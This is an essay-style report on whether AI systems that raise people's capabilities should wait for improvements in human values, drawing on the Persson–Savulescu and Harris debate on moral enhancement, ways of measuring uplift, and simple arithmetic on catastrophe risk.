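# Should AI That Makes People More Capable Wait Until Their Values Improve?

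## What capability uplift, value improvement and waiting mean

Since 2008 moral philosophers have disagreed about whether it is safe to make people cleverer without also making them morally better. Ingmar Persson, of the University of Gothenburg, and Julian Savulescu, of Oxford, began the dispute by arguing that as drugs, genetics and scientific progress in general make people more capable, a few ill-disposed people can cause more damage. AI systems that explain, plan and write on request now give ordinary users abilities they would otherwise lack, which raises the same worry. Much of the philosophical literature predates these systems, so applying it to them takes some care. Whether AI should wait for better values depends heavily on how one defines uplift, improvement and waiting.

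Suppose two people bring the same problem to the same AI model. One works on vaccines and cannot get a sample of virus to grow. The other wants to cause an epidemic and has the same difficulty. The model suggests likely faults and helps each of them interpret the results, and both get further than they would have alone. Such knowledge is dual use, meaning that it serves both protection and attack. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a study funded by Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States, makes a similar point, that findings from research on AI help are useful both for reducing risk and for legitimate discovery. The two people differ in what they want. Fekete (2026) writes in *Yes, we can! But should we?*, an essay on future technologies for reshaping the brain, that "greater capability and greater worth are different things."

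### Capability uplift

Capability uplift is how much more a person can achieve with AI help than with the other tools available. Much of the disagreement about its size is about the baseline, which is what the person could achieve with those other tools.

Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) apply the idea to harm in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*. They want researchers to measure how much a model adds to a user's ability to do damage beyond what open documents, search engines and ordinary software already allow. Their minimum experiment has three conditions: people using conventional tools such as web search, the AI alone, and people using the AI. The AI-alone condition matters because a person who scores well with help may have done little more than pass on the model's answer. Their main measure, *U*, is performance with AI divided by performance without it.

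Measuring uplift as a ratio instead of a difference can change which of two people gained more. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI help raises the vaccine researcher's score on a 100-point test of laboratory work from 60 to 90 and the would-be attacker's from 2 to 20. The researcher gained more points, 30 against 18, but the attacker has the higher ratio, with a *U* of 10 against 1.5. A public health official would want to know whether a score of 20 is enough to cause an epidemic, and neither figure shows that. If the attacker had started from zero, *U* would be infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a warning flag because someone who could not do the task at all now can.

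The choice of baseline also affects policy. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of AI companies' safety policies, quotes one developer's danger threshold as "material uplift" beyond "other publicly available research or tools", and criticizes the developer for not defining "material". The word "tools" is also vague. If it includes AI models already on the market, each new model may add only a little to the last one, even while a person with the newest model can do far more than anyone could with a search engine. A company that compares each model only with the previous one could therefore report low uplift every time while the total uplift grows.

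People also use the word "uplift" in more than one way. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a set of proposed standards for experiments on AI users, notes that the UK AI Safety Institute has used it for help to people with harmful aims, while the research organisation RAND uses it for any gain in human performance. The guidelines avoid it as a main label because it implies that AI access makes people better at a task, when access may make no difference or make them worse. This report uses "uplift" only for gains, whether they serve good or bad ends.

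### Cognitive and moral enhancement

Cognitive enhancement means raising a person's powers of thought, memory or attention by education, drugs, devices or other means. The familiar example is drugs such as methylphenidate (Ritalin) and modafinil, which some healthy people take to concentrate. *Cognitive gene enhancements and the capitalist meritocracy* reports that the share of people who use cognitive enhancers ranges from 2% to 45.6% across international samples, a spread wide enough to suggest that the surveys did not all measure the same thing. In *Cognitive Enhancement*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the researcher Anders Sandberg use the term more broadly, for any amplification of the mind's core capacities through better "internal or external information processing systems". They observed that computing had so far brought the most dramatic gains.

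*Human Enhancement Ethics* (2008), the introduction to a collection that Savulescu and Bostrom edited, describes two camps in the ethics of enhancement. Transhumanists wanted people to be free to transform themselves quite radically, while bioconservatives thought that people should not substantially alter human biology. Many bioconservative arguments were about how enhancement affects other people. For example, someone who takes a drug to become cleverer may beat everyone else to the available jobs.

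Thomas Douglas, then at Oxford, looked for a kind of enhancement that would avoid the objection about unfair advantage. In *Moral Enhancement*, Douglas (2008) proposed that a person morally enhances herself if she changes herself in a way that one could reasonably expect to leave her with morally better motives, "taken in sum", than she would otherwise have had. By motives he meant the mental or neural states that will move a person to act unless an opposing motive prevents it. His examples of moral enhancement were weakening an aversion to certain racial groups and weakening impulses towards violent aggression. The objection largely doesn't apply to such changes, because better motives in one person tend to help everyone else.

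Moral enhancement, as Douglas defines it, is evidence that a person has improved, but not that the person is safe to help. The definition compares whole sets of motives, so a would-be attacker could become kinder to his family, more honest and less quick to anger, and count as morally enhanced, while still wanting to start an epidemic. It also depends on what could reasonably be expected of a change, so a treatment with a good record can qualify even if it fails in a particular case. Douglas did not claim that an enhanced person would necessarily act better. He also did not limit the idea to medicine, since self-education can qualify.

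Other writers include moral judgement as well as motives, and moral enhancement here means an intervention that aims at either. Biomedical interventions of this kind are usually called moral bioenhancement. Value improvement is a broader term for any lasting change that leaves people with better motives or better moral judgement. A school, a drug or a change in public opinion might produce it, as might an AI system that gives moral advice, if such advice works.

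Persson and Savulescu (2008), writing in the same special issue as Douglas, went beyond his claim that people may morally enhance themselves and argued that humanity urgently needs moral enhancement. They most feared what they call Ultimate Harm, an act that makes worthwhile life on Earth impossible forever. John Harris, a British bioethicist, became their chief critic. In *Moral Enhancement and Freedom* (2010), he answered that education and general cognitive enhancement are the only reliable ways to make people morally better, and that science is the best hope against most disasters. Persson and Savulescu were still replying to him in *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason* (2016), where they called him one of their most persistent critics.

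The literature grew quickly. Specker, Focquaert and colleagues (2014), in *The ethical desirability of moral bioenhancement*, reviewed 85 publications and concluded that many authors had overestimated what the science could do. They wanted less discussion of morally enhancing all of humanity and more of treating specific disorders. Their criticism counts against proposals for a morality pill more than against the half of the argument about growing capability, because AI has made people more capable without any pill.

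### Whether AI help counts as cognitive enhancement

In *AI as IA*, Erler and Müller (2023) distinguish enhancement from the use of a tool. An enhancement in the full sense changes how a person functions. Their example of a tool is a calculator, which does a long multiplication for its owner without changing her own ability at arithmetic. Since much near-term AI may be like the calculator in this respect, they propose a wider category, intellectual augmentation, which covers any improvement in decision-making or mental performance. Augmentation that also changes how the person functions is enhancement, and the rest is "simply" augmentation.

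In 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go, in four games out of five. AlphaGo could not place the stones itself, so a DeepMind employee sat across from Lee and put them where the program indicated. Nyholm (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and Human Enhancement*, asks whether that employee had been enhanced. He imagines a man who barely knows the rules and receives the moves through a hidden earpiece. An onlooker would take this man for a genius at Go. On Nyholm's account, AI can let people behave *as if* they were cognitively enhanced, and one might say that it gives them artificial intelligence in a rather literal sense. Nyholm doubts that such a player deserves praise for the win, since the player has shown no special effort or talent.

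On a rival view, the AI becomes part of the user's mind. The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued in 1998 that a notebook can be part of a person's memory if it is reliably at hand, easy to consult and automatically trusted. AI models don't fit these conditions well. Nyholm reports that Chalmers himself has suggested that a system like ChatGPT may work too independently to count as an extension of its user. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) questions the condition of automatic trust, because accepting whatever the machine produces is the main way teams of people and AI go wrong. On this view, a language model that someone uses well is "consulted, not extended".

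In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026), people performed 16 to 24 percentage points better with AI than alone. Users who better understood what the AI did and did not know performed better with it, but that skill gave them no advantage when they worked alone. This looks more like augmentation than enhancement, at least over the length of an experiment. AI may still enhance some people in the full sense, since a patient user may learn a subject from it and retain that knowledge.

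The distinction hardly matters for the risk of an epidemic. An attacker who follows good enough instructions without understanding them can do as much damage as one who has mastered the biology. The distinction matters more when someone proposes to take the AI away. *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism* (2026) argues that an institution needs a much stronger justification for disrupting something a person thinks with than for changing an ordinary tool. If that is right, a vaccine researcher has a stronger claim to keep an assistant she has organised years of work around than to keep a new piece of software.

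### How an assistant differs from a pill

Persson, Savulescu and Harris argued mainly about drugs, genes and general scientific progress. An AI assistant differs from a pill or an implant in several ways that affect the case for waiting, though this comparison goes beyond their debate.

An AI model that runs on its provider's computers is much easier to take back than a drug or an implant, because the provider can close an account at once. A drug has to wear off, and a surgical implant takes another operation to remove. Erler and Müller list scarring, bleeding, infection and brain damage among the risks of invasive brain-computer interfaces. Specker and colleagues record a suggestion that irreversibility may distinguish biomedical means of moral improvement from traditional ones. Yet withdrawing AI does not restore the person exactly as she was. An attacker who is banned keeps any instructions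 he has saved. People may also be left worse off. *ChatGPT produces more "lazy" thinkers* (2025) describes an earlier experiment on essay writing in which people who had worked with a language model still underperformed after the researchers took it away.

A provider can also monitor its users by keeping records of their requests and looking for a pattern over several weeks. A maker of stimulants can't monitor its customers' thoughts this way. Brain-monitoring headsets come a little closer, but Erler and Müller note doubts about whether they can tell attention to work from attention to a phone. A written request usually reveals far more about a person's plans than a headset's readings do.

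*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* lists model updates as a threat to research, because a company may change the model behind a service and leave nobody able to repeat the original experiment. Updates can also improve safety, since a provider that finds its model too helpful to attackers can alter it for every user at once. But an update may also make the model more powerful. Someone who passed a background check in January, when the model could do little harm, may have a much more powerful one by June without anyone having checked them again.

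The most important difference is that an AI assistant can refuse one request and grant the next, while a stimulant that sharpens attention sharpens it for whatever its user takes up. An AI model can help a man with his tax return, decline to help him with a pathogen, and then go back to the tax return. A provider can therefore withhold uplift in one dangerous subject and still give it freely in harmless ones, which was never possible with a drug for general intelligence. The case of the virus that will not grow shows a weakness of selective refusal. Both people typed the same question, so a model that judges by the question alone must help both or neither.

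The provider holds all of these controls, and Erler and Müller warn that a company could program an AI adviser to steer users towards the company's interests. The controls also depend on the provider keeping the model on its own machines. Once a developer has published a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, anyone with suitable hardware can run a private copy that the developer cannot monitor, update or switch off.

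### Three senses of waiting

Anyone who proposes waiting needs to specify when it should end. *The epidemiology of moral bioenhancement* quotes Persson and Savulescu as holding that the growth of human powers "must be balanced by moral enhancement on our part". One way to make this precise is to require that values improve fast enough to keep the risk of grave misuse from rising as capability spreads. This demands less than moral perfection or a guarantee that no one will ever misuse a powerful tool. What people should do in the meantime is a separate question, on which writers on enhancement have held quite different views.

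Waiting as a halt means withholding uplift from everyone until values have improved. Harris reads Persson and Savulescu this way, saying they seem to want cognitive enhancement "put on hold" until moral enhancement is perfected and universal. Under a halt, AI would refuse to help both the attacker and the vaccine researcher in the stubborn virus example, and everyone who might have benefited from her vaccine would lose out too. The researcher's good character would make no difference, since a halt lasts until people in general have improved.

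In *Getting Moral Enhancement Right*, Persson and Savulescu (2011) deny that they ever asked for this. They point out that finding biomedical means of moral improvement will take a great deal of science, so it would hardly be coherent for them to hold back the enhancement that might speed science up. They ask, "Why can't we have both?" and propose to channel some of that research into moral bioenhancement. In this sense, waiting means giving priority to improving values while uplift continues. In the case of the two users, both still get their answer today, and the attacker remains as dangerous as before until the improvement reaches him.

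Harris had some textual grounds for his reading. He quotes a passage in which Persson and Savulescu wrote that, to eliminate the risk, moral enhancement would have to extend "to all of us". Gordon and Ragonese, in *Cognitive and Moral Enhancement*, also find the fear of a long delay reasonable, given how far off effective moral enhancement is. But it is clear enough from the 2011 paper that Persson and Savulescu recommend giving moral enhancement priority. A harder question is whether someone who thinks the danger is as grave as they do can consistently recommend no more than that.

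Gordon and Ragonese instead propose waiting as an entry condition, which means giving uplift only to people who pass a test of values, intentions or trustworthiness. At first, only researchers trying to develop moral enhancement would receive advanced cognitive enhancement, under regulation. Once those researchers had found a safe and effective method, members of the public could receive cognitive enhancement too, if they accepted moral enhancement first.

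Gordon and Ragonese do not apply their plan to AI when they set out these stages. If it were applied, the opening stage would exclude the vaccine researcher as well as the attacker, because she works on vaccines and not on morals. A later stage would admit both if both took the treatment, and safety would then depend on whether the treatment had removed the attacker's motive for causing harm. AI companies can use a looser version, the trusted access programme, which gives vetted users a stronger or less restricted model than the public gets. Such a programme could admit the vaccine researcher immediately and keep the attacker out. But the company has no moral treatment to give its users, so it has to find out who is asking and why. It can't learn this from the question about the virus, which reads the same from either of them.

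## The argument that growing power makes a few bad people more dangerous

An AI company that vets its users to keep out one attacker among thousands must believe that a single attacker can do enormous damage. Persson and Savulescu gave a general argument for that belief, which runs roughly like this:

1. It is much easier to cause great harm than to do an equal amount of good.
2. As science advances, small groups and even single people become able to harm millions.
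3. A population as large as the Earth's is bound to contain a few people who are immoral enough to want to.
4. Human morality evolved for life in small groups, and it copes badly with technology that reaches across the world.
5. So scientific progress is in one respect for the worse, and faster progress is worse still, until people find and apply effective means of moral enhancement.

The fourth point in their own summary, which Harris quotes in full, is that moral enhancement on the necessary scale is not possible now and probably won't be soon. The idea about small groups comes instead from their explanation of why human morals have fallen so far behind human technology.

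If science gives more people the power to do harm, and some of them have bad intentions, then science makes things worse in that respect, whether or not harming is easier than helping. The relative ease of harm matters when we ask whether the extra power science gives everyone else could make up for the danger.

### Whether harming is easier than helping

In 2007 a gunman at Virginia Tech killed 32 people in a couple of minutes. Persson and Savulescu commented that it is almost never possible to save 32 lives in so short a time. Harris called the comment "manifestly absurd" and gave the example of Jasper Schuringa, who was on a flight to Detroit with 290 people aboard in December 2009 when another passenger tried to set off a bomb. Schuringa jumped on the man and helped the crew drag him away.

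Harris's other main example was vaccination. Smallpox killed an estimated 300 to 500 million people in the twentieth century, until a World Health Organization campaign eradicated it. Because a permanent preventive measure keeps saving people every year, Harris thought it would probably save at least as many as the disease had killed. Vaccines take a long time to develop, but he pointed out that semiautomatic handguns did too.

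Persson and Savulescu replied that they had never denied that such rescues happen. Their point was that people get fewer chances to save many lives than to take many. Anyone with a car in a city could kill several pedestrians today by driving into a crowd, but most drivers will never be in a position to save as many. Schuringa could save a planeload of people only because somebody had brought a bomb on board. The WHO smallpox programme took ten years and had to reach every country, including the worst governed, whereas deliberately releasing the virus would take much less time and less medical knowledge. Even if vaccinating people were as easy as infecting them, killers would still have other methods.

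Persson and Savulescu considered an awkward counterexample to their own argument. Most people in rich countries could save around 1,350 lives over a lifetime by giving to effective charities, far more than almost any murderer kills. They replied that donors can do this only because the world is so unequal and other people have already built the charities. A fair comparison, they said, would remove the laws and security measures that restrain killers and add "harm agencies" that sell cheap ways of killing. In saying this, they may have conceded more than they wanted. If the balance between harm and help depends so much on which institutions exist, it is partly a matter of policy, and people who worry about it can try to change the institutions.

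They also compared a human life to a house of cards, which collapses if one card is removed and stands only if nearly all of them stay in place. A killer removes one condition of life and destroys all the good in the victim's future. They argued that a rescuer can't claim credit for all the good in the rescued person's future, because that future also depends on countless other things. So killing would do more harm than rescue does good, even if the two were equally easy.

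This is hard to reconcile with the same paper's definition of benefiting someone, which is making her better off than she would be without the action. If a man pulls a drowning girl out of a river and she lives for another seventy years, by that definition he has given her all seventy, because she would have had none of them without him. That is as many years as he would have taken from her by pushing her in. The house of cards better supports a different point, that a careless act is more likely to do harm than good because there are many ways to break a working system and few ways to keep it working.

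The asymmetry is clearest with Ultimate Harm, which has no opposite because nobody can guarantee that worthwhile life will continue forever. Harris objected that if a madman can destroy the world with a doomsday machine, someone else can save it just as quickly by killing him first. Persson and Savulescu replied that the rescuer saves the world only until the next madman or asteroid. They seem right about this extreme case, provided that life is on the whole worth living, which they assume. But most harm is far less severe. After an epidemic that killed a million people, the survivors could still develop a vaccine that saved two million. The special badness of Ultimate Harm therefore doesn't determine how to weigh ordinary disasters against ordinary benefits.

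### How many people have the power

In the mid-twentieth century, a few states acquired enough nuclear weapons to destroy the world. Persson and Savulescu expected that in this century "perhaps millions" of people would acquire comparable power through biological weapons and other new technologies. Others in the field share this expectation. The philosopher David DeGrazia, quoted by Specker and colleagues, wrote that a few individuals can increasingly acquire the technical means of "inflicting terrible harm".

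These forecasts are difficult to quantify. Sotos (2017), a physician in the California National Guard, tried to do so in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* by searching a database of medical research. He found about 1.56 million names on papers about genetic techniques published from 2008 to 2015, roughly 180,000 of them on five or more papers. He took the smaller figure as a rough guide to how many people could exploit a civilisation-ending genetic technique if somebody discovered one. No such technique is known, so this is an estimate of how many people have the relevant training, and most of them may lack much else that an attack would require.

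The designs of nuclear weapons are comparatively well known, yet Sotos counts only about two people who could end civilisation with them, the leaders of the United States and Russia. He includes only those who can make or obtain a weapon and also deliver it on a sufficient scale. A germ that spreads by itself would make delivery easier, though he doesn't think it would remove the difficulty altogether.

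The danger depends greatly on how many people could cause a catastrophe. *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) supposes that each of 180,000 people has a one-in-a-million chance every year of creating a plague that ends civilisation. Civilisation would then have a median lifespan of 3.8 years. If the attack also required money, staff and equipment, so that only 2,755 people or organisations could manage it, the median would be 251 years. Science plausibly gives more people destructive power, but nobody seems to know how many, even to within a factor of ten.

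### Who would use it

Harris accepted that one bad person might "spoil things for the rest of us", since nobody can rule it out. But he complained that Persson and Savulescu wrote almost entirely about wickedness. He cited the astronomer Martin Rees, who had warned that an incompetent person could also cause a disaster, and that a global village will have its global village idiots. Harris gave the nuclear disasters at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl as examples of accident and negligence.

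Persson and Savulescu agreed that incompetence is dangerous. They said they had concentrated on malevolence because they were arguing for moral enhancement, and that they had claimed only that it is necessary to remove the danger, not that it is sufficient. This is a good answer logically, but it leaves open how much of the danger better morals would remove, which someone deciding where to spend research money would want to know.

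A second difficulty is that wanting to kill many people is different from wanting to end the world. The Virginia Tech killings are evidence that some people will murder dozens of strangers, but not that anyone with the means would choose Ultimate Harm. Persson and Savulescu's argument works only if a few people want to destroy everything or if people with lesser aims would do so by accident.

More recently, Persson and Savulescu have put more emphasis on accidental harm. The philosopher William MacAskill had argued for optimism about the far future because, he said, people sometimes do good for its own sake but rarely do bad for its own sake. In *On the prospects of longtermism* (2024), Persson and Savulescu agree with him about motives, but answer that people also cause harm as a means to power or wealth, as a side effect of looking after their own families, or by mistake. They argue that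 these harms may outweigh the good that people intend, since harming is "in general" easier than benefiting.

This makes the danger more believable, since it no longer depends on anyone wanting the end of the world. In 2008 they feared a "morally corrupt minority", but the dangerous people in the 2024 essay are mostly ordinary and care too much about their own side, so screening for villains would miss nearly all of them.

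### The arithmetic of keeping pace

Suppose that *N* people are able to cause a catastrophe, and that each has a chance *p* of doing so in any given year. The chance that one person doesn't cause a catastrophe is 1 − *p*. If people act independently, the chance that nobody causes one is (1 − *p*)ᴺ, so the chance of at least one catastrophe in the year is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ. Sotos uses the same formula, extended over many years. To take invented numbers, if *p* is one in ten million, the yearly chance of at least one catastrophe is about 9.5% with a million people and about 63% with ten million.

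| People able to cause a catastrophe | Each person's chance per year | Chance of a catastrophe within a year | Chance within ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1 in 10 million | 9.5% | 63% |
| 10 million | 1 in 10 million | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 10 million | 1 in 20 million | 39% | 99% |
| 10 million | 1 in 100 million | 9.5% | 63% |

When *p* is this small, the risk depends almost entirely on *N* times *p*. Values are therefore improving fast enough only if the average person's chance of causing a catastrophe falls as fast as the number of capable people grows. If that number grows tenfold over five years, the chance has to fall tenfold, or about 37% a year, to keep the risk the same.

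Sotos calculates that if civilisation had a median lifespan of 600 years with a fixed number of capable people, the median would fall to about 190 years if that number grew by only 1% a year.

A world can pass this test and still be unsafe. In the last row of the table, values have kept pace perfectly, yet the chance of catastrophe within ten years is 63%. Anyone who starts from a risk that high should want values to improve much faster than capability spreads, or want some other protection as well.

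The third row concerns Harris's village idiot. Suppose that half of each person's chance comes from malice and half from blunders, and that moral enhancement removes all the malice but no blunders. Each person's chance falls to one in twenty million, and the yearly risk with ten million capable people is still 39%. On these assumptions, removing all malice is not enough to pass the test. The even split is invented, like the other figures, and better motives might also make people more careful. But if blunders cause much of the risk, training and safer equipment could do more good than improving motives.

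The same average risk can also come from a few people. Suppose only a hundred of the original million pose any threat, each with a one in a thousand chance per year. The yearly risk is again about 9.5%, and making the other 999,900 people kinder would not reduce it. Sotos describes the extreme case, in which a single person acquires the skills in order to end civilisation and is certain to use them. Widespread moral improvement helps against such people only if it reaches them or leads those around them to notice and intervene.

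The newcomers may also differ from the people who were already capable. If the original million keep their one in ten million chance but each of the nine million newcomers has twice that, the yearly risk rises to about 85% instead of 63%.

All these figures assume that people act independently, which is doubtful. *The epidemiology of moral bioenhancement* compares unethical behaviour to an infection that passes from person to person, and cites work that models terrorist ideology in this way. Suppose that ten million capable people together make an average of one attempt a year, but that attempts always come in groups of ten. A group would then occur once every ten years on average, and the chance of any attempt in a given year would be about 9.5% instead of 63%. If one success is enough to end everything, this clustering makes the world safer. Imitation makes it more dangerous, however, if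 it draws in people who would otherwise have done nothing. The paper also argues that moral enhancement might protect everyone once enough people had taken it, much as vaccination does.

The definition of a catastrophe also matters. Sotos reports an earlier model with ten billion people, each of whom has a one in ten million chance per year of releasing an agent that kills half the population. In that model, humanity lasts 8,000 years on average before fewer than 4,000 people remain. Yet ten billion people would make about a thousand such attacks in the first year. Presumably humanity lasts so long only because each attack also kills half of the potential attackers.

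The individual chance in the formula can fall without better values. Cooks and pilots have hundreds of lives in their hands every day, and Persson and Savulescu credit the law and security measures with discouraging them from abusing the opportunity. Sotos treats a good defence as reducing the number of people able to end civilisation, since a germ that doctors can cure no longer gives anyone that power. A tenfold growth in capability might therefore call for a tenfold improvement in policing, medicine and morals combined, which is less daunting than a tenfold improvement in morals alone.

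### Morality made for small groups

For most of human history, people lived in societies where everyone knew everyone else, and their tools affected only their immediate surroundings. Persson and Savulescu think that human morality is still adapted to this way of life. People have a strong sense of justice towards members of their own group and a weak one towards outsiders. In *Moral Hard‐Wiring and Moral Enhancement*, a later defence of their position, they suggest that morality evolved to help small cooperative groups compete for resources.

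If this is right, it may explain why rich countries have done so little about climate change and distant poverty. It explains the lone attacker much less well. A man who shoots the people around him breaks the rules of small-group morality, and would have been a danger in a prehistoric village too. The premise is therefore a reason to improve nearly everybody, but it lends little support to the fear of a few bad people. The two problems probably need different treatment. In *An Unfit Future*, Coyne (2018) criticised Persson and Savulescu for oversimplifying the ecological crisis.

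How much the evolutionary history matters is also open to question. *On the use of evolutionary mismatch theories in debating human prosociality* argues that what ultimately counts is whether a moral disposition is undesirable and whether people can change it. The philosophers Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell had argued that hostility to outsiders is a flexible response, not a fixed trait, and that biomedical enhancement is therefore unlikely to play a major role in moral progress. In *The evolution of moral progress and biomedical moral enhancement*, Persson and Savulescu replied that they were willing to accept this flexibility and had never thought evolution had hard-wired people for such hostility, but that biomedical means might still have a significant role.

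Once both sides agree that morals can change, they disagree mostly about how fast. Persson and Savulescu think that people's morals have improved very little compared with their technology since the time of Confucius, Buddha and Socrates. But they also quote the psychologist Steven Pinker's estimate that if the wars of the twentieth century had killed the same proportion of people as the wars of a typical tribal society, two billion would have died instead of 100 million. This twentyfold difference is larger than the tenfold fall in the invented example, and it came about without any moral drug. It is weak evidence about the danger from rare individuals, though, because fewer deaths in war need not mean fewer people who would use a terrible weapon if they had one. The change was also far slower than the spread of modern technology. Persson and Savulescu add that weapons became so much more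 powerful that one outbreak of violence could now wipe out all life on Earth.

### What Persson and Savulescu recommend

Like Harris, Elizabeth Fenton thought the argument led to a halt in scientific progress. In *The perils of failing to enhance*, she found it difficult not to read it as advice to slow science down until people understood moral enhancement better. The 2008 paper gave some support to this reading. It compared scientific progress to a lottery with a 1% chance of losing everything and a 2% chance of winning a little, which Persson and Savulescu thought it "almost crazy" to enter. Anyone who takes that comparison seriously would presumably want scientific progress to stop.

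Fenton replied that the prize is small only for people who already live well. Someone with an incurable disease or a failing harvest may gain a great deal from faster science. The objection is strong, because the lottery is obviously a bad bet only if the prize is small. If the prize is large, judging the bet requires knowing the actual chances, and the 1% and 2% were only illustrations.

Someone can accept that science is "in one respect for the worse" and still favor continuing it. Writing and schools have presumably helped some people to do harm, but few would say that earlier generations should have done without them. *The Harms of Enhancement and the Conclusive Reasons View* uses these examples to argue that the harms of enhancement need not be a conclusive reason against it, since enhancement also benefits people who don't receive it. Persson and Savulescu had themselves said that they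 were not trying to settle whether the good in scientific progress outweighs the bad, and they complained that Harris had ignored this.

Persson and Savulescu later defended a stronger claim. They suggested that technological development became for the worse *all things considered* roughly half a century ago, when science first provided the means of Ultimate Harm, and that this remains so for as long as people can't handle those means responsibly. *The turn for ultimate harm* (2011), their reply to Fenton, also defends the view that science has put humanity in a perilous condition. Gordon and Ragonese share Harris's worry about delay because, if the risks of cognitive enhancement are unacceptable and only moral enhancement can remove them, cognitive enhancement apparently has to wait.

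Persson and Savulescu reject that inference. Their reply to Harris makes clear that they want moral enhancement to take priority but do not want a halt. They add that there is "almost no chance of turning the clock back" on humanity's destructive power, so the remaining hope is to control how people use it. A person can consistently regret that a technology exists and still oppose a halt, just as someone who regrets sailing into a storm may think it unwise to stop the engine.

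It is less clear whether Persson and Savulescu's premises favour priority over a halt. In the invented example, a halt holds the yearly risk at 9.5% until values improve. Letting capability spread tenfold would be safer only if it brought that improvement in less than a tenth of the time. If values took fifty years to improve under a halt, they would have to improve in less than five with uplift. Persson and Savulescu don't show that faster science would speed up moral progress that much, and they admit that moral bioenhancement will take "quite possibly too much time".

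Persson and Savulescu have since called for a broader effort. *Moral Hard‐Wiring and Moral Enhancement* denies that biomedical treatment would be a "magic bullet" and puts it alongside social and cultural measures. Their 2024 essay is about as far from proposing a halt as their premises allow, since it calls for moral enhancement and "perhaps also cognitive enhancement" so that people can better predict the consequences of their actions.

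### Which premises hold for AI help

In 2011 Persson and Savulescu listed AI among the technologies that might let people destroy life on Earth. They did not discuss assistants that help people with their own projects, so applying the premises to such assistants goes beyond what they wrote.

The claim that power is spreading to more people fits AI well, at least for knowledge. The authors Sotos counted needed years of training, whereas an AI model can explain the same techniques to someone with none. But a person still needs materials, equipment and a way to deliver the weapon. AI help makes someone newly dangerous only if knowledge was the last thing they lacked, and the example of nuclear weapons suggests that this may be true of fewer people than one would think.

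The number of people who use AI is also a poor measure of how many people it makes dangerous. Every user of a mind-sharpening drug would count towards *N*, but an AI model can keep most of its users out of that count by refusing dangerous requests. Suppose a hundred million people use a model and its refusals fail for one user in a thousand. At most 100,000 people then get dangerous help, and most of them will have no use for that help. A general argument against making people more capable is therefore weaker against AI than against drugs, as long as the refusals work.

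It is harder to say whether AI makes harm easier relative to benefit. Defenders have to protect every part of a system, and much of that work is tedious checking, which costs less with AI. A hospital that could never afford to have experts examine all its software might be able to have an AI model do it. Other defences take more than checking. A vaccine needs trials and factories, and then somebody has to give it to millions of people, as the WHO found with smallpox.

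AI users, like any large population, include a few people with bad intentions, and the people who newly gain skills through AI may be worse than average. A person who learns biology at a university spends years among teachers and colleagues who might notice something wrong. An attacker who learns from an AI model can avoid them, and may no longer need an accomplice who could lose his nerve and call the police. People who skip the training also miss its safety lessons, so accidents may become more likely, unless the model is good at warning them.

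Independence looks least plausible for AI. If someone finds a way round a model's refusals and posts it online, everyone who reads the post can use it until the provider fixes the fault. The number of people with access to dangerous help could grow tenfold in an afternoon. No school, drug or change in public opinion could make people ten times less likely to misuse that help that quickly, so keeping pace with such sudden jumps would have to depend on the provider's controls and society's other defences.

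## What waiting would cost, and whether it defeats itself

A society that doubts its defences against a sudden jump in dangerous capability could hold the capability back until people's values improve. In the meantime, people would die of things the capability might have prevented, and the delay might also slow that improvement in values.

### The costs of delay

Harris thought that waiting for moral enhancement would lead to a "day-by-day accumulation of premature death and suffering" from causes that faster science might have removed. He took the idea partly from the social historian Barrington Moore Jr, who held that anyone who counts the victims of a revolution should also count the people the old order killed in normal years. In the same way, someone who delays a cure should count the patients who die before it arrives. Harris also expected cognitive enhancement to save some lives at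 once, by keeping pilots, long-distance drivers and emergency medical staff alert.

He also expected the wait to be very long. Scientists would first have to develop moral enhancement, which might take any length of time. It would then have to reach everyone, and more years would pass before anyone could tell whether it had worked.

Persson and Savulescu (2012) give some support to this forecast in *Moral Enhancement as a Possible Way Out*, a chapter of *Unfit for the Future*. They estimate that hundreds of millions of people would probably need the treatment. They also concede that moral enhancement could not realistically stop a few "morally warped individuals" from turning powerful technology to bad ends, so they think states will need extensive surveillance as well. If they are right, a halt that lasts until nobody poses a threat will never end. A halt with a lower standard could end,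 but somebody would have to set that standard.

Persson and Savulescu can't easily answer Harris by saying that letting people die of a disease is not as bad as helping a murderer. They hold in their book that once people have the power to change what nature does, they are responsible for what they let it do and must justify it. Harris found it ironic that Savulescu, who had earlier opposed delays in medical innovation because they lead to deaths, now seemed to want one. The charge doesn't apply to Savulescu if, as he and Persson say, they never wanted a halt, but it does apply to anyone who wants one for AI.

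Few people would die if a halt took away AI help with tasks like tax returns. A halt that spared medical research would therefore avoid much of the death toll that worried Harris. But it would also allow the question about the virus that will not grow, no matter who sent it.

### A break-even calculation

Harris accepted that if haste would cost more lives than delay, there would be good reason for caution. The two sides therefore disagree partly about numbers. Suppose, with invented figures, that a ten-year halt costs a million lives a year, or ten million in all, and that about eight billion people are alive. Ten million is 0.125% of eight billion. In expected lives, the halt repays its cost if it lowers the chance of losing everyone by more than 0.125 percentage points, for example from 1% to less than 0.875%. The general rule is:

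reduction needed = (years of delay × lives lost per year) ÷ lives at stake

Anyone who fears Ultimate Harm will probably find such a small reduction plausible. Persson and Savulescu quote Martin Rees's judgement that civilisation has at most an even chance of surviving to the end of the century. If the risk were the same every year, an even chance over a hundred years would mean a 6.7% chance of disaster in any decade. A halt would then have to remove only about a fiftieth of one decade's risk. Persson and Savulescu accept that Rees may have exaggerated somewhat, and civilisation could end without everyone dying.

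However, the reduction has to be permanent. Suppose a halt keeps the world safe for ten years but values are no better when it ends. People then get the same capability and run the same risk ten years later. The ten safer years are worth something, but ten million people have died and the risk has only been postponed. On this calculation, a halt is worthwhile only if something improves while it lasts.

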